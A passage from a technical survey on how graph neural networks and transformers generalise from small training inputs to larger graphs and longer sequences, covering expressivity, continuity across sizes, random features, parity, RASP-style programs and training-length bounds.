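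$$\gamma_*=\left(1+\frac{\delta_K}{\kappa}\right)^{-2/(3^K-1)}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average number of components minus one, and $\delta_K$ measures how incomplete the spread of information is after $K$ repetitions. $\gamma_*$ is below 1 as long as the spread is incomplete, because shrinking the unfinished part lowers the training error.

In their example, the training graph has eight separate paths of 4 nodes each, and $K$ is 3. The formula then gives a shrinkage of 0.02 per cent at the training depth, rising to 0.6 per cent after 6 repetitions, 39 per cent after 10 and 78 per cent after 11. On two separate paths of 16 nodes each, the trained network identified every connection correctly after 6 repetitions. It missed connections with too few repetitions and added false ones with too many. If the network reports a connection whenever its normalised score exceeds one half, the theorem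 guarantees correct answers for 6 to 10 repetitions.

The model could represent the correct value $\gamma=1$, so expressive power was not the obstacle. Training with more repetitions brings $\gamma_*$ closer to 1 and widens the useful range, though it can slow training. Because the weight matrices have a fixed size, the number of nodes cannot change, so the result concerns only longer paths within a graph of 32 nodes.

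### Separating expressivity from preference

Architecture affects both which functions a network can express and which of those functions gradient descent tends to learn. Repetition lets a network express more functions, since 30 layers cannot carry information across hundreds of edges, however they are trained. To isolate the effect on learning, an experiment has to compare networks that can all express the target function.

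Xu and colleagues trained feedforward networks that used $x^2$ in place of ReLU. A two-layer network trained on a quadratic function extrapolated correctly beyond the training range, but a four-layer network did not. The deeper network can also express the function exactly if its layers are wide enough. Because $(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2=4x$, a layer of squares can pass a number on unchanged, so the network could copy its input through the extra layers and square it once. But it can also express polynomials of higher degree, and training evidently led to one of those.

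Tang and colleagues make a similar comparison for graphs. They removed the biases (added constants) from the feedforward parts of their network. Without biases, a ReLU network satisfies $f(\lambda x)=\lambda f(x)$ for every $\lambda>0$, so its output is a straight line along every ray from the origin. Shortest-path lengths have the same property, because doubling every edge weight doubles the length of every path.

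A network with biases can express everything that the same network can express without them, since training could set the biases to zero. Yet restoring the biases reduced the success rate on large lobster graphs from 100 to 48.9 per cent. (The paper gives the size as 1,000 nodes, but another figure in the same comparison matches its results for 500.) Biases also worsened generalisation in the 30-layer versions when only the edge weights grew. With edge weights 16 times as large as in training, the relative error stayed at 0.03 without biases but rose from 0.06 to 0.54 with them.

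In both comparisons, the network limited to a smaller class of functions generalised better, which expressivity alone cannot explain. Which function a network learns also depends on how it is trained. The training labels determined whether the recurrent networks of Wang and colleagues used extra steps well or badly. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a network with minimum aggregation stayed accurate when applied three times in a row only if training had penalised large weights.

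## Whether uniform expressivity is the right property to ask for

Uniform expressivity requires only that good weights exist. Some researchers therefore want a stronger property, usually a limit on how fast the output can change that holds at every graph size. Others think uniform expressivity already demands too much, because nobody runs a network on graphs of unlimited size.

### Node degree has no finite cover

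The theorem by Wittig and colleagues, which guarantees a small error on graphs of every size after regularised training on a suitable finite set, relies on a finite cover. This is a finite set of training inputs such that every input, of any size, is within a chosen distance of one of them. If the network and the target both change slowly with distance, a network that fits the target well on the cover also fits it well on every other input.

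One layer of sum aggregation computes a node's degree exactly on every graph, so degree is about the simplest function that a network can express uniformly. Yet it has no finite cover when degrees are unlimited. Take any distance $d$ between nodes, whether in the same graph or in different ones, for which the degree has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$. In the complete graph on $n$ nodes, every node has degree $n-1$. For a node $u$ in that graph and a node $v$ in the complete graph on $m$ nodes,

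$$|n-m| = |\deg(u)-\deg(v)| \le L\,d(u,v),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d(u,v)\ge\frac{|n-m|}{L}.$$

With $L=1$ and a radius of one half, a training node from the complete graph on 10 nodes covers only complete graphs of 10 nodes. With a larger radius $R$, it covers only complete graphs whose sizes differ from 10 by at most $LR$. Any finite training set therefore leaves infinitely many complete graphs uncovered, whatever distance we choose. This also holds for any class of networks that can express everything 1-WL distinguishes, because the first round of 1-WL already records degrees. Vasileiou and colleagues describe the general conflict between a finite cover, which requires graphs to lie close together, and a bounded slope, which requires them to lie far enough apart.

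A sum network may still be able to learn degrees, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition for learning and the lemma shows only that this condition fails. Wittig and colleagues accordingly call such functions "(possibly) not learnable". For example, suppose a model with two weights, $w$ and $c$, predicts $wk+c$ at a node with $k$ neighbours. This class contains the degree function, so the lemma applies to it, but fitting one node of degree 1 and one of degree 2 forces $w=1$ and $c=0$, which is right for every graph.

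The lemma still reflects a real difficulty. Under the theorem, any network with a small enough training loss is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at every size. No such guarantee can hold for degree, because the output error caused by a small error in $w$ grows with the number of neighbours, as it did for the edge counter.

The same argument applies to $|V|^2$, since the squares of two different numbers of nodes differ by at least 3. That target has no finite cover either, yet the virtual-node network trained on graphs of up to 50 nodes predicted it well on graphs of up to 200. A network can evidently generalise to four times the largest training size when no finite cover exists, but this theory doesn't explain why.

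### Continuity across sizes

Levin and colleagues begin by asking which small inputs and which large ones should count as the same. For graphs, their answer is duplication. Replace every node by two copies, and join two copies whenever the original nodes had an edge between them. On the four-node graph from the beginning (a triangle with one extra node attached), this gives:

| Quantity | Original | After duplication |
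|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4 | 8 |
| Degrees | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 4, 6, 2, each twice |
| Degree divided by number of nodes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | the same, each twice |
| Edges | 4 | 16 |
| Twice the edges divided by nodes squared | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Triangles | 1 | 8 |
| Six times the triangles divided by nodes cubed | 0.094 | 0.094 |

A function is compatible with duplication if duplicating the input leaves its output unchanged. This holds for densities but not for counts. To compare a graph of 4 nodes with one of 6, one can duplicate the nodes of each until both graphs have 12, match the nodes as well as possible, and measure the average difference between the two sets of edges. This puts graphs of all sizes into a single space. Adding the limits of convergent sequences completes the space, and for graphs these limits are the graphons from the previous experiments on mixed sizes. A network is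 continuous across sizes if its output changes continuously over the completed space.

Inputs can also grow in other ways, which suit different architectures. The clearest case is a set of numbers, which has no edges. A simple set network applies a small feedforward network to each element, aggregates the results, and applies another to the aggregate. Adding zeros or repeating every element the same number of times extends a small set.

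| Aggregation | Adding zeros | Repeating every element |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | continuous, if a zero contributes nothing | incompatible |
| Mean | incompatible | continuous |
| Maximum | incompatible | compatible, but continuous only for the strictest distance |

A set of 1,000 zeros and a set of 999 zeros and a single 1 illustrate the last entry. Matched elements differ by 0.001 on average, and the means also differ by 0.001, but the maxima differ by 1. The maximum is continuous only if the distance between two sets is defined as the largest difference between matched elements, which is also 1 here.

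Among graph networks, Levin and colleagues prove continuity for message passing that divides the neighbours' sum by the total number of nodes, provided its feedforward parts have finite Lipschitz constants. Invariant Graph Networks, which alternate general order-independent linear layers with ReLUs, are not even compatible. Some of their operations produce entries that grow with the graph, and dividing by the number of nodes fixes these. Division doesn't fix the operations that write numbers onto the diagonal of a matrix, because duplicating a node should turn one diagonal entry into a filled two-by-two block. Levin and colleagues drop the incompatible operations to obtain a new network, GGNN, and then drop the operations whose effect has no size-independent limit to obtain a continuous version.

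Continuity gives a guarantee, but a loose one for small graphs. Let the training set contain $N$ graphs of $n$ nodes each, sampled from graphons. The difference between the training error and the error on the graphons themselves goes to zero when both $N$ and $n$ grow. If $n$ stays at 50, part of the bound remains however many graphs one collects, because a sample of 50 nodes only roughly resembles its graphon. For graphs with random edges, the bound on the difference between a network's outputs at sizes $n$ and $m$ is proportional to

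$$(\log n)^{-1/4}+(\log m)^{-1/4}.$$

Increasing both graph sizes, $n$ and $m$, from a thousand nodes to a million lowers this bound by only 16 per cent. The bound shrinks much faster for graphs formed by evaluating a smooth graphon on a regular grid, where it is proportional to $1/n+1/m$.

### Matching the network to the target

Levin and colleagues then trained networks on small inputs of a single size and tested them on larger ones. In four tasks, the input was a set of random points from a Gaussian distribution, and the target was the distribution's entropy or the mutual information between some of its coordinates. Each input set had 500 points in training and up to 4,500 in testing. At 500 points, the networks with sum, mean and maximum aggregation made similar predictions. At 4,500, the sum network's outputs had grown very large, and the mean network had the lowest error.

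In another task, the target was the largest distance of any point from the origin. The points lay on a random circle, with 20 points in training and up to 200 in testing. This time maximum aggregation did best, the mean came second and the sum again failed.

Uniform expressivity alone would not have clearly predicted the sum network's failures. By the earlier theorem on bounded features, a wide enough sum network can imitate either of the others, and Gaussian samples rarely go far beyond such bounds. But these networks had only 50 units per layer, so having too few units may have contributed to the failures. The mean network's second place on the circle task is easier to explain, because averages nearly determine the answer. The average position gives the circle's centre, and the average squared distance from the origin then gives its radius.

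For graphs, the target was a weighted triangle density at each node. The networks had about 2,000 parameters each. They were trained on graphs of 50 nodes and run on graphs of up to 2,000 nodes.

| Network | Compatible | Continuous | On large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing, sum divided by $n$ | yes | yes | poor |
| Invariant Graph Network, with normalisation | no | no | outputs diverged |
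| GGNN | yes | not in the distance that suits the target | reasonable |
| Continuous GGNN | yes | yes | best |

Message passing had the recommended continuity and still did badly, which the authors attribute to its inability to count triangles. GGNN lacked the continuity and did better. So continuity doesn't replace expressive power, and the authors also say that aligning a network with the right notion of size is not enough if it cannot express the target. They leave open when such models can approximate every suitable function on the limit space, and *Any-dimensional invariant universality* (2026) takes up that question.

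All of these targets were continuous in one of the spaces above, so the tests provide little evidence about counts or distances. Counting edges is incompatible with duplication, but adding isolated nodes to a graph leaves the count unchanged. If the distance between two graphs is the number of edges by which they differ, the count is even Lipschitz, with constant 1. But the guarantee also assumes that the input space is compact, and therefore has finite covers, and this assumption fails here. A graph with a million edges is very far from every small graph, so continuity gives no useful information about its count. The degree lemma shows that no other distance would help. Continuity across sizes therefore supports learning from small graphs only where large graphs resemble small ones, and whether they do depends on the target as much as on the network.

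### What a size-independent limit rules out

A network whose output changes slowly with its input at every size cannot express every function. Nerem and colleagues prove a size-independent Lipschitz constant $L$ for certain networks with mean, maximum or minimum aggregation, which cannot count edges, as noted earlier. Networks that divide the neighbours' sum by the number of nodes also have such a constant. They also prove that all of these networks fail to express some targets whose only values are 0 and 1, even when every node receives a random feature to distinguish it.

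The random features change with every run, so the prediction is the average output over many draws. To use these features to tell nodes apart, a network must respond to the differences between them, and in a large graph many of these differences are tiny.

This is why the reduction to colours works. We can choose a finite palette of feature values such that every possible feature lies within $\delta$ of one of them, and round each node's random feature to the nearest one. No feature moves by more than $\delta$, so the output moves by at most $L\delta$, whatever the size of the graph. If the features are numbers between 0 and 1 and $L=10$, rounding to 100 evenly spaced colours changes the prediction by at most 0.05. Up to this error, a network with continuous random features can therefore do no more than a network with 100 random colours, even on a graph with a million nodes, where many nodes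 must share a colour.

The counterexample exploits these coincidences. It uses many pairs of blocks, each pair consisting of the two triangles and the six-node ring from the 1-WL example. Gadgets that Cai, Fürer and Immerman introduced in 1992 connect the pairs into two different large graphs, $G$ and $H$. Failing to tell the triangles from the ring in even one pair makes $G$ and $H$ indistinguishable.

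With $q$ equally likely colours, all six nodes of a block get the same colour with probability $q\cdot q^{-6}=q^{-5}$. Both blocks of a pair are plain in this sense with probability $q^{-10}$, and message passing then has nothing to distinguish them by. A draw is useful only if this happens in none of the $k$ pairs, which has probability

$$(1-q^{-10})^k.$$

For two colours, about one draw in 17,500 is useful with 10,000 pairs, and about one in 300 million with 20,000 pairs. The average outputs on $G$ and $H$ therefore approach each other as the graphs grow. If the target is 1 on every $G$ and 0 on every $H$, the network's error on one of the two graphs must approach at least one half.

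Earlier arguments against universality relied on problems that no fast algorithm is known to solve. The obstacle here is different, because 2-WL, a version of the colour refinement test that colours pairs of nodes, distinguishes $G$ from $H$ in polynomial time. The failure also persists if all graphs have bounded degree, or if no two nodes are more than a few edges apart.

The theorem gives no reason to expect failure on graphs of ordinary size. With the palette of 100 colours, a pair of plain blocks has probability $10^{-20}$, so this construction would need around $10^{20}$ pairs before it caused a failure. Smaller counterexamples may exist.

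Random colours also allow these networks to solve useful problems with resources that don't depend on graph size. One such problem is deciding whether a simple path of four nodes starts at a given node. If every node gets one of four colours at random, a particular path gets four different colours with probability $4!/4^4$, or about 0.094, and a network can then find it without confusing its nodes. With fifty random colourings, the network finds an existing path with probability 99 per cent, in a graph of any size. Without colours, message passing cannot solve this problem, because it cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes, which contains such a path, from two separate triangles, which don't.

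Nerem and colleagues trained networks on random graphs of 16 or 32 nodes to find bridges, edges whose removal cuts off a small part of the graph. On graphs of 512 nodes, accuracy rose with the number of colours, while constant features gave exactly 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. They also took a network trained on 20-node graphs to find nodes in triangles and rounded its random features to two values per coordinate. This lowered its area under the ROC curve on 100-node graphs only from 94.0 to 93.4, where 50 is chance. For these tasks at least, the size-independent limit reduced performance only slightly.

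### When more expressive networks do worse

If some limit on a network helps, extra expressive power might do harm. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, examine this for networks more expressive than 1-WL. They generated random graphs and labelled each one by whether it had more cycles of length 3 and 4 than the median. Several of the networks received cycle counts as extra node features. All of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the training graphs. The table lists test accuracy for one family of random graphs, from the least to the most expressive network.

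| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| Message passing with counts of triangles | 86.6% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

The network given counts of cycles up to length 4 had exactly the numbers that define the label, so it is unsurprising that it did best. Comparing it with the network given counts up to length 7 is fairer, since both had the counts they needed and the second also had irrelevant ones. The second network scored 1.3 points lower, a difference of about two standard deviations. The three most expressive networks did about as well as ordinary message passing, but they had to learn to identify the cycles, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was too much expressive power or a harder learning problem.

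The accompanying theory gives a bound in which the test error is at most the training error plus two terms. One grows with the size and weights of the network and shrinks with more training data. The other is proportional to

$$\xi=\max_{G\ \text{in test}}\ \min_{H\ \text{in training}}\ \mathrm{dist}(G,H),$$

the distance from the training set to the most isolated test graph. The distance compares the surroundings of the nodes in the two graphs, as far as the network can see them. A more expressive network sees more differences, so $\xi$ can only stay the same or rise. If the labels depend only on the coarser features, the extra distance brings no benefit.

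But a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. Maskey and colleagues' bound is around $10^4$ and an older method's is $10^{16}$, but an error rate can't exceed 1. They treat the bounds as qualitative guides. Their training and test graphs also came from the same distribution, so none of these experiments tested larger graphs. Still, the theorem suggests why size would matter. It covers networks with a sum readout, whose outputs can grow with the graph. Graphs of very different sizes must lie far apart for these outputs to change slowly with distance, so $\xi$ grows as the test graphs get larger.

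The theory and the cycle experiment both concern the power to tell graphs apart, which differs from uniform expressivity. They are evidence against adding power for its own sake, but a network that cannot express the target function must still fail on some inputs, as message passing did on triangle density.

### Letting the network grow with the graph

Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto (2024) raise the opposite objection in *Is Uniform Expressivity Too Restrictive?*. They study yes-or-no properties of nodes, built from node colours with "not", "and" and "at least $N$ neighbours have property P". For each such property, one sum network with the clipped ReLU function, which cuts its input off below 0 and above 1, can express it on all graphs. They prove that networks with sigmoid or tanh functions cannot do this for every such property. Researchers had previously conjectured that the sigmoid was just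 as expressive as the clipped ReLU.

Their example asks whether all neighbours of a node have at least two neighbours themselves. With $\mathrm{clip}(x)=\min(1,\max(0,x))$, two layers are enough. First, each node of degree $k$ computes a flag,

$$\mathrm{clip}(4-2.5k),$$

which is 1 for $k=1$ and 0 for every larger degree. Each node then adds up its neighbours' flags to get $F$ and outputs $\mathrm{clip}(1.5-2F)$, which is 1 if there are no flags and 0 otherwise. Slightly different weights give the same answers on every graph, because the clipping removes the error. In this respect the task is much easier than counting edges, where the smallest error in a weight grows with the graph. Uniform expressivity treats the two cases alike, although only one of them leaves room for imprecise training.

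A sigmoid never reaches 0. If the flag is the sigmoid of $15-10k$, where $k$ is the node's degree, a node of degree 1 gets 0.993 and a node of degree 2 gets 0.0067. With ten neighbours of degree 2, the flags add up to 0.067, which is easy to tell from a real flag. With 150 such neighbours they add up to 1, and the network can no longer tell them from a single neighbour of degree 1. Larger weights only raise the number of neighbours at which this happens. For any sigmoid network, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto find two trees whose roots have different correct answers but almost equal network outputs.

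Extra layers can sharpen the flags. The authors combine a few sigmoids into a function that keeps 0 and 1 fixed and is flat at both points, so that it turns a small error into something like its square. If it squared the error exactly, one application would reduce 0.0067 to 0.000045, small enough for about 22,000 neighbours, and a second would be enough for about 500 million. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the largest degree $\Delta$. With arctan, each application shrinks the error only by a constant factor, and the growth is logarithmic. For a property that takes $d$ steps to build, the update network needs at most this many units, with logarithms to base 2:

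| Function | Units needed | $d=4$, $\Delta=10$ | $d=4$, $\Delta=1{,}000$ | $d=4$, $\Delta=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped ReLU | $4d$ | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Sigmoid or tanh | $\big(9+4\log(2+\log(\Delta+2))\big)\,d$ | 76 | 93 | 107 |
| Arctan | $\big(10+3.5\log(\Delta+2)\big)\,d$ | 90 | 180 | 319 |

A sigmoid network that handles a million neighbours is only about 40 per cent larger than one that handles ten. Sigmoid networks fail the standard of uniform expressivity because they must grow with the number of neighbours, but no user would notice growth this slow.

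In one experiment, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto set the weights by hand and measured the gap between a network's outputs on pairs of trees with different correct answers. The gap was always 1 for the clipped ReLU network. For arctan networks with up to 8 sharpening steps, the gap shrank considerably on trees with more than about 1,500 nodes. With 10 steps for one property and 12 for the other, it stayed close to 1 up to 4,000 nodes.

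In the other experiment, sigmoid and clipped ReLU networks learned the same two properties from random graphs of 50 to 2,000 nodes, and the sigmoid networks had slightly lower errors. Uniform expressivity evidently gave no advantage in learning here. But the test graphs covered the same range of sizes as the training graphs, and their average degree was always 5. At that degree the theory predicts hardly any difference between the two activation functions, so the result can't show which network would transfer better to larger degrees.

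The construction suggests that someone could train such a network on small graphs and reuse it on much larger ones. Each update applies a linear formula whose weights depend only on the property, then sharpens the result $\ell$ times. The largest degree affects only $\ell$, so a user could learn the linear part on small graphs and raise $\ell$ for larger ones without retraining, or choose an $\ell$ large enough for a million neighbours from the start. The learned flags would only need to be close enough to 0 or 1 for the sharpening to correct them.

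However, training may not produce flags at all. A network trained only on nodes with ten neighbours can also solve the task with intermediate values, which further sharpening would distort. Similarly, recurrent networks trained only on final answers got worse when they ran for more steps than in training. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto also suspect that repeated sharpening produces very large gradients, which would make a deep version hard to train. They did not train networks with repeated sharpening or test trained networks on graphs larger than those in the training set.

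## Evidence from transformers trained on short sequences and tested on long ones

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, as input. The transformers below are causal, like most language models, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the output at the last position predicts the next token. The same weights work at every length, except for the positional encodings, which are vectors that mark each token's position. Researchers have gone further with sequences than with graphs in trying to predict which expressible functions networks will learn.

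### Parity

The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. One fixed transformer can do this at every length, provided its attention can select the single position with the highest score. Put a start marker at position 0 and the $n$ bits at positions 1 to $n$, and let $k$ be the number of 1s. In the first layer, the last position averages over the whole sequence and obtains $k/(n+1)$ and, from the start marker, $1/(n+1)$. In the second layer it gives each position $i$ the score

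$$2i\cdot\frac{k}{n+1}-i^2\cdot\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{k^2-(i-k)^2}{n+1},$$

which is highest at $i=k$. If the positional encodings also mark each position as odd or even, the network can read the answer there. For the string 1011, $k$ is 3 and the scores at positions 0 to 4 are 0, 1, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.6. These weights are fragile, though. The best position leads by only $1/(n+1)$, and the encodings have to contain $i$ and $i^2$ for positions beyond the training lengths.

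Training does not find such a solution. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy on parity was no better than chance once the test strings were five or more tokens longer than the training strings. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that a four-layer transformer failed even to learn its training set of 65,536 eight-bit examples. Only 256 different eight-bit strings exist, so a small lookup table would be enough, but training accuracy stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent in all five runs.

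Altabaa and colleagues favour an explanation that Hahn and Rofin proposed in 2024. Changing any one of the $n$ bits reverses the answer to parity. For majority (whether 1s outnumber 0s), only about $\sqrt n$ of the bits have this effect, averaged over all strings. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing a function as sensitive to its input as parity must also be sensitive to small changes in its weights. The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated and hard for gradient descent to reach.

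### Short programs as a predictor

Zhou and colleagues looked for a rule that separates parity from tasks on which transformers generalise. They started from RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but may do no other arithmetic with positions. This rules out the parity construction above, which squares positions.

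"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to compute the task at every length, the task must have a short RASP-L program, and there must be no shorter program that fits the training data but fails on longer inputs. The first condition is uniform expressivity, and the last resembles the requirement that training graphs rule out bad weights. The second adds a guess about which solutions training tends to find.

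| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | nearly perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copy a string of distinct symbols | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
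| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | none known | fails |
| Add two numbers | none known | chance level |
| Parity | none known | chance level |

The training data also mattered. Networks trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all, much like the edge counter trained at one density. In addition problems with letters marking corresponding digits, networks could add longer numbers, but not when a carry ran through more digits than in training, as in 381 + 619. Random numbers rarely produce long carries. When the researchers made all carry lengths equally common in the training data, the networks generalised to these cases too.

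Networks could learn parity when they output intermediate steps. For each 1 in the input, they output its position label and whether the count of 1s so far was odd or even. Most networks trained on strings of more than 35 bits then solved strings of 50 bits. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that repeating a layer more often on longer inputs improved length generalisation on parity, copying and addition. This is the same remedy as recurrence in graph networks.

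*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that RASP mainly describes what transformers can express. A small network might find a short program by chance, but a large one with random starting weights mixes many computations, so a short program may not be easy for it to learn.

### An idealised learner that succeeds

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner takes all transformers that accept up to $n$ tokens and match the target on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, then picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest among them. Complexity combines the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty on attention that depends on position alone, which discourages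 accidental links between positions too far apart to occur together in training.

The theorem covers targets that one idealised transformer can compute at all lengths while using positions only in local or periodic ways, such as "the previous token" or "every third token". For these targets, once $n$ is large enough, every transformer the learner picks by fitting inputs up to length $n/2$ is correct up to length $n$. In the proof, bounded complexity leaves only finitely many different algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake on some input. The learner discards a wrong algorithm once $n/2$ reaches the length of that input.

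Limited precision is essential here. For example, a rule might accept a string if $\alpha$ times the number of 1s is at least the number of 0s. The rules for $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=1.01$ agree on every string of up to 200 bits and first disagree on strings with 100 ones and 101 zeros. If $\alpha$ could be any real number, strings up to any fixed length would not be enough to determine it.

### A C-RASP program

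To show which tasks the theorem covers, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language for writing programs that count. At each position, a program computes yes-or-no values and whole numbers. In the basic version, a program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition. The extended version also allows the local and periodic conditions.

The basic version can check in seven lines whether brackets are balanced. The table shows the program's run on the string "())(". The answer is the value of the last line at the last position.

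| Line | What it computes at each position | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$: number of opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | $Z$: number of closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | $V$: is $A<Z$? | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | $E$: number of positions so far where $V$ is yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | $M$: is $E=0$? | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | $B$: is $A=Z$? | no | yes | no | yes |
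| 7 | $D$: are $M$ and $B$ both yes? | no | yes | no | no |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but line 3 detects that the second closing bracket comes too early, and line 4 keeps a record of it. The same seven lines work for strings of any length.

A transformer can carry out each count by spreading its attention evenly, which gives the share of positions that satisfy the condition. Comparing two shares gives the same result as comparing the two counts, because the shares have the same denominator. Mean aggregation on graphs can compare numbers of neighbours in the same way, without using the degree. However, one bracket among 10,000 positions changes a share by only 0.0001. The theory handles such small differences with an activation function that jumps from 0 to 1, which ordinary transformers don't have.

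No C-RASP program computes parity, even in the extended version. On a string that repeats a single letter, every count in a basic program eventually grows at a constant rate or stops growing. Beyond some length, the result of each comparison therefore stops changing, so the program can't keep alternating its answer between odd and even as the string grows. The extended version's periodic conditions let a program recognise an even length, but they don't help it count the 1s when every 1 is surrounded by the same suitably long runs of 0s, because all the 1s are then in equivalent positions.

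Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths of up to 50 and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150. Their tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 but failed on the four, including one task that looks trivial, deciding whether the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Transformers can express all 17 languages in principle, so expressive power alone would not have predicted the result. The researchers searched for hyperparameters that worked well on lengths up to 100, so success means that at least one setting generalised, though others may not have.

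The idealised learner has access to every input up to a given length, fits them all perfectly and comes arbitrarily close to the lowest complexity, whereas real training by gradient descent uses a sample and may stop at a poor solution. Huang and colleagues leave the dynamics of training to future work.

In an experiment in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, made extrapolation worse. The idealised learner also favours small weights, so real training can behave differently from the idealised case. With weight decay, performance on longer contexts peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55 per cent higher on RULER, a long-context benchmark, but accuracy later fell to almost half of that. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of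 the network during training, helped considerably. In the shortest-path experiment by Nerem, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the graph network needed a penalty on large weights to stay accurate when applied repeatedly.

### How long the training sequences must be

The theorem guarantees success beyond some training length but does not specify that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP in general. For programs up to a given size, a training length is sufficient if any two programs that disagree on some string also disagree on a string of at most that length. When programs can nest one count inside another, as the bracket program does, the shortest sufficient length grows faster than any computable function of program size.

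The proof turns an equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if the counts of each letter in the string solve the equation. The program therefore differs from one that rejects everything exactly when the equation has a solution. If someone could calculate a string length long enough to reveal any difference between the two programs, testing all strings up to that length would settle whether a solution exists. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can settle this for every equation.

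A better training method would not remove the problem, because if two programs agree on all the training strings, any learner sees the same data whichever program produced it. But the theorem concerns only the worst program of each size. For majority, an earlier result by Chen and colleagues implies that fairly short strings are enough to identify it, at least among programs without nested counts.

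Yang and colleagues show that, for transformers that compute everything at a fixed precision, it is enough to train on inputs up to a length exponential in the size of the program to generalise to longer ones, and that some programs need training inputs this long. Fixing the precision reduces what transformers can express, since they can no longer compute majority at every length.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies the trade-off between the length and number of training strings, again at fixed precision and without positional encodings. Two such transformers that agree on all strings up to some length $C$ agree on every string. As the input gets longer, each network moves through a series of internal states and never returns to one it has left. For example, if the task is to check whether all 15 letters of an alphabet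 have appeared, the state changes whenever a new letter appears and stays the same after the fifteenth. $C$ is an upper limit on the number of times the two networks' joint state can change.

With $s$ equally likely letters, each new letter causes the next change with probability at least $1/s$. The share of random strings of length $K$ that reach a final state is therefore at least

$$a_C(K)=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K,\tfrac1s)\ge C\big),$$

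the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ attempts. The bound on the error for longer strings is proportional to $1/(N\,a_C(K))$, where $N$ is the number of training strings. The table works this out for $s=2$ and $C=10$. It sets the number of strings to 1 for the case in which every string reaches a final state.

| Training length $K$ | Share reaching a final state | Strings needed | Tokens needed |
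|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, so a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. Beyond about 25 letters, extra length only adds tokens. If the strings are shorter than $C$, the theory gives no guarantee, however many there are.

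Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary gradient-based training, using Adam. They evaluated the networks on strings five times as long as the training strings and kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. In all three families of tasks, far fewer training strings were needed when the strings were longer. One family involved detecting whether a string contains every letter. With 15 letters, a random string needs to be about 50 letters long on average to contain them all, and a string shorter than 15 never does. The bounds predict the shape of the trade-off between the length and number of training strings, but their constants are too large to give realistic training lengths. The closest parallel for graphs is the edge-counting experiment, in which adding one graph of 100 nodes to the training set removed most of the error.

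### Chain of thought

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before it outputs a token. Chain of thought lets the network do more computation by writing intermediate tokens, which it then uses as further input. With suitable weights, a transformer that uses chain of thought can simulate any computer program.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that length generalisation is guaranteed for far fewer tasks than transformers with chain of thought can express. If the alphabet is fixed and a C-RASP program can produce the whole chain of thought, the task lies in TC⁰. This is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Transformers without chain of thought are already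 limited to TC⁰. For any task outside TC⁰, the idealised learner fails for infinitely many training lengths if the test lengths grow fast enough. This doesn't exclude generalisation to, say, twice the training length.

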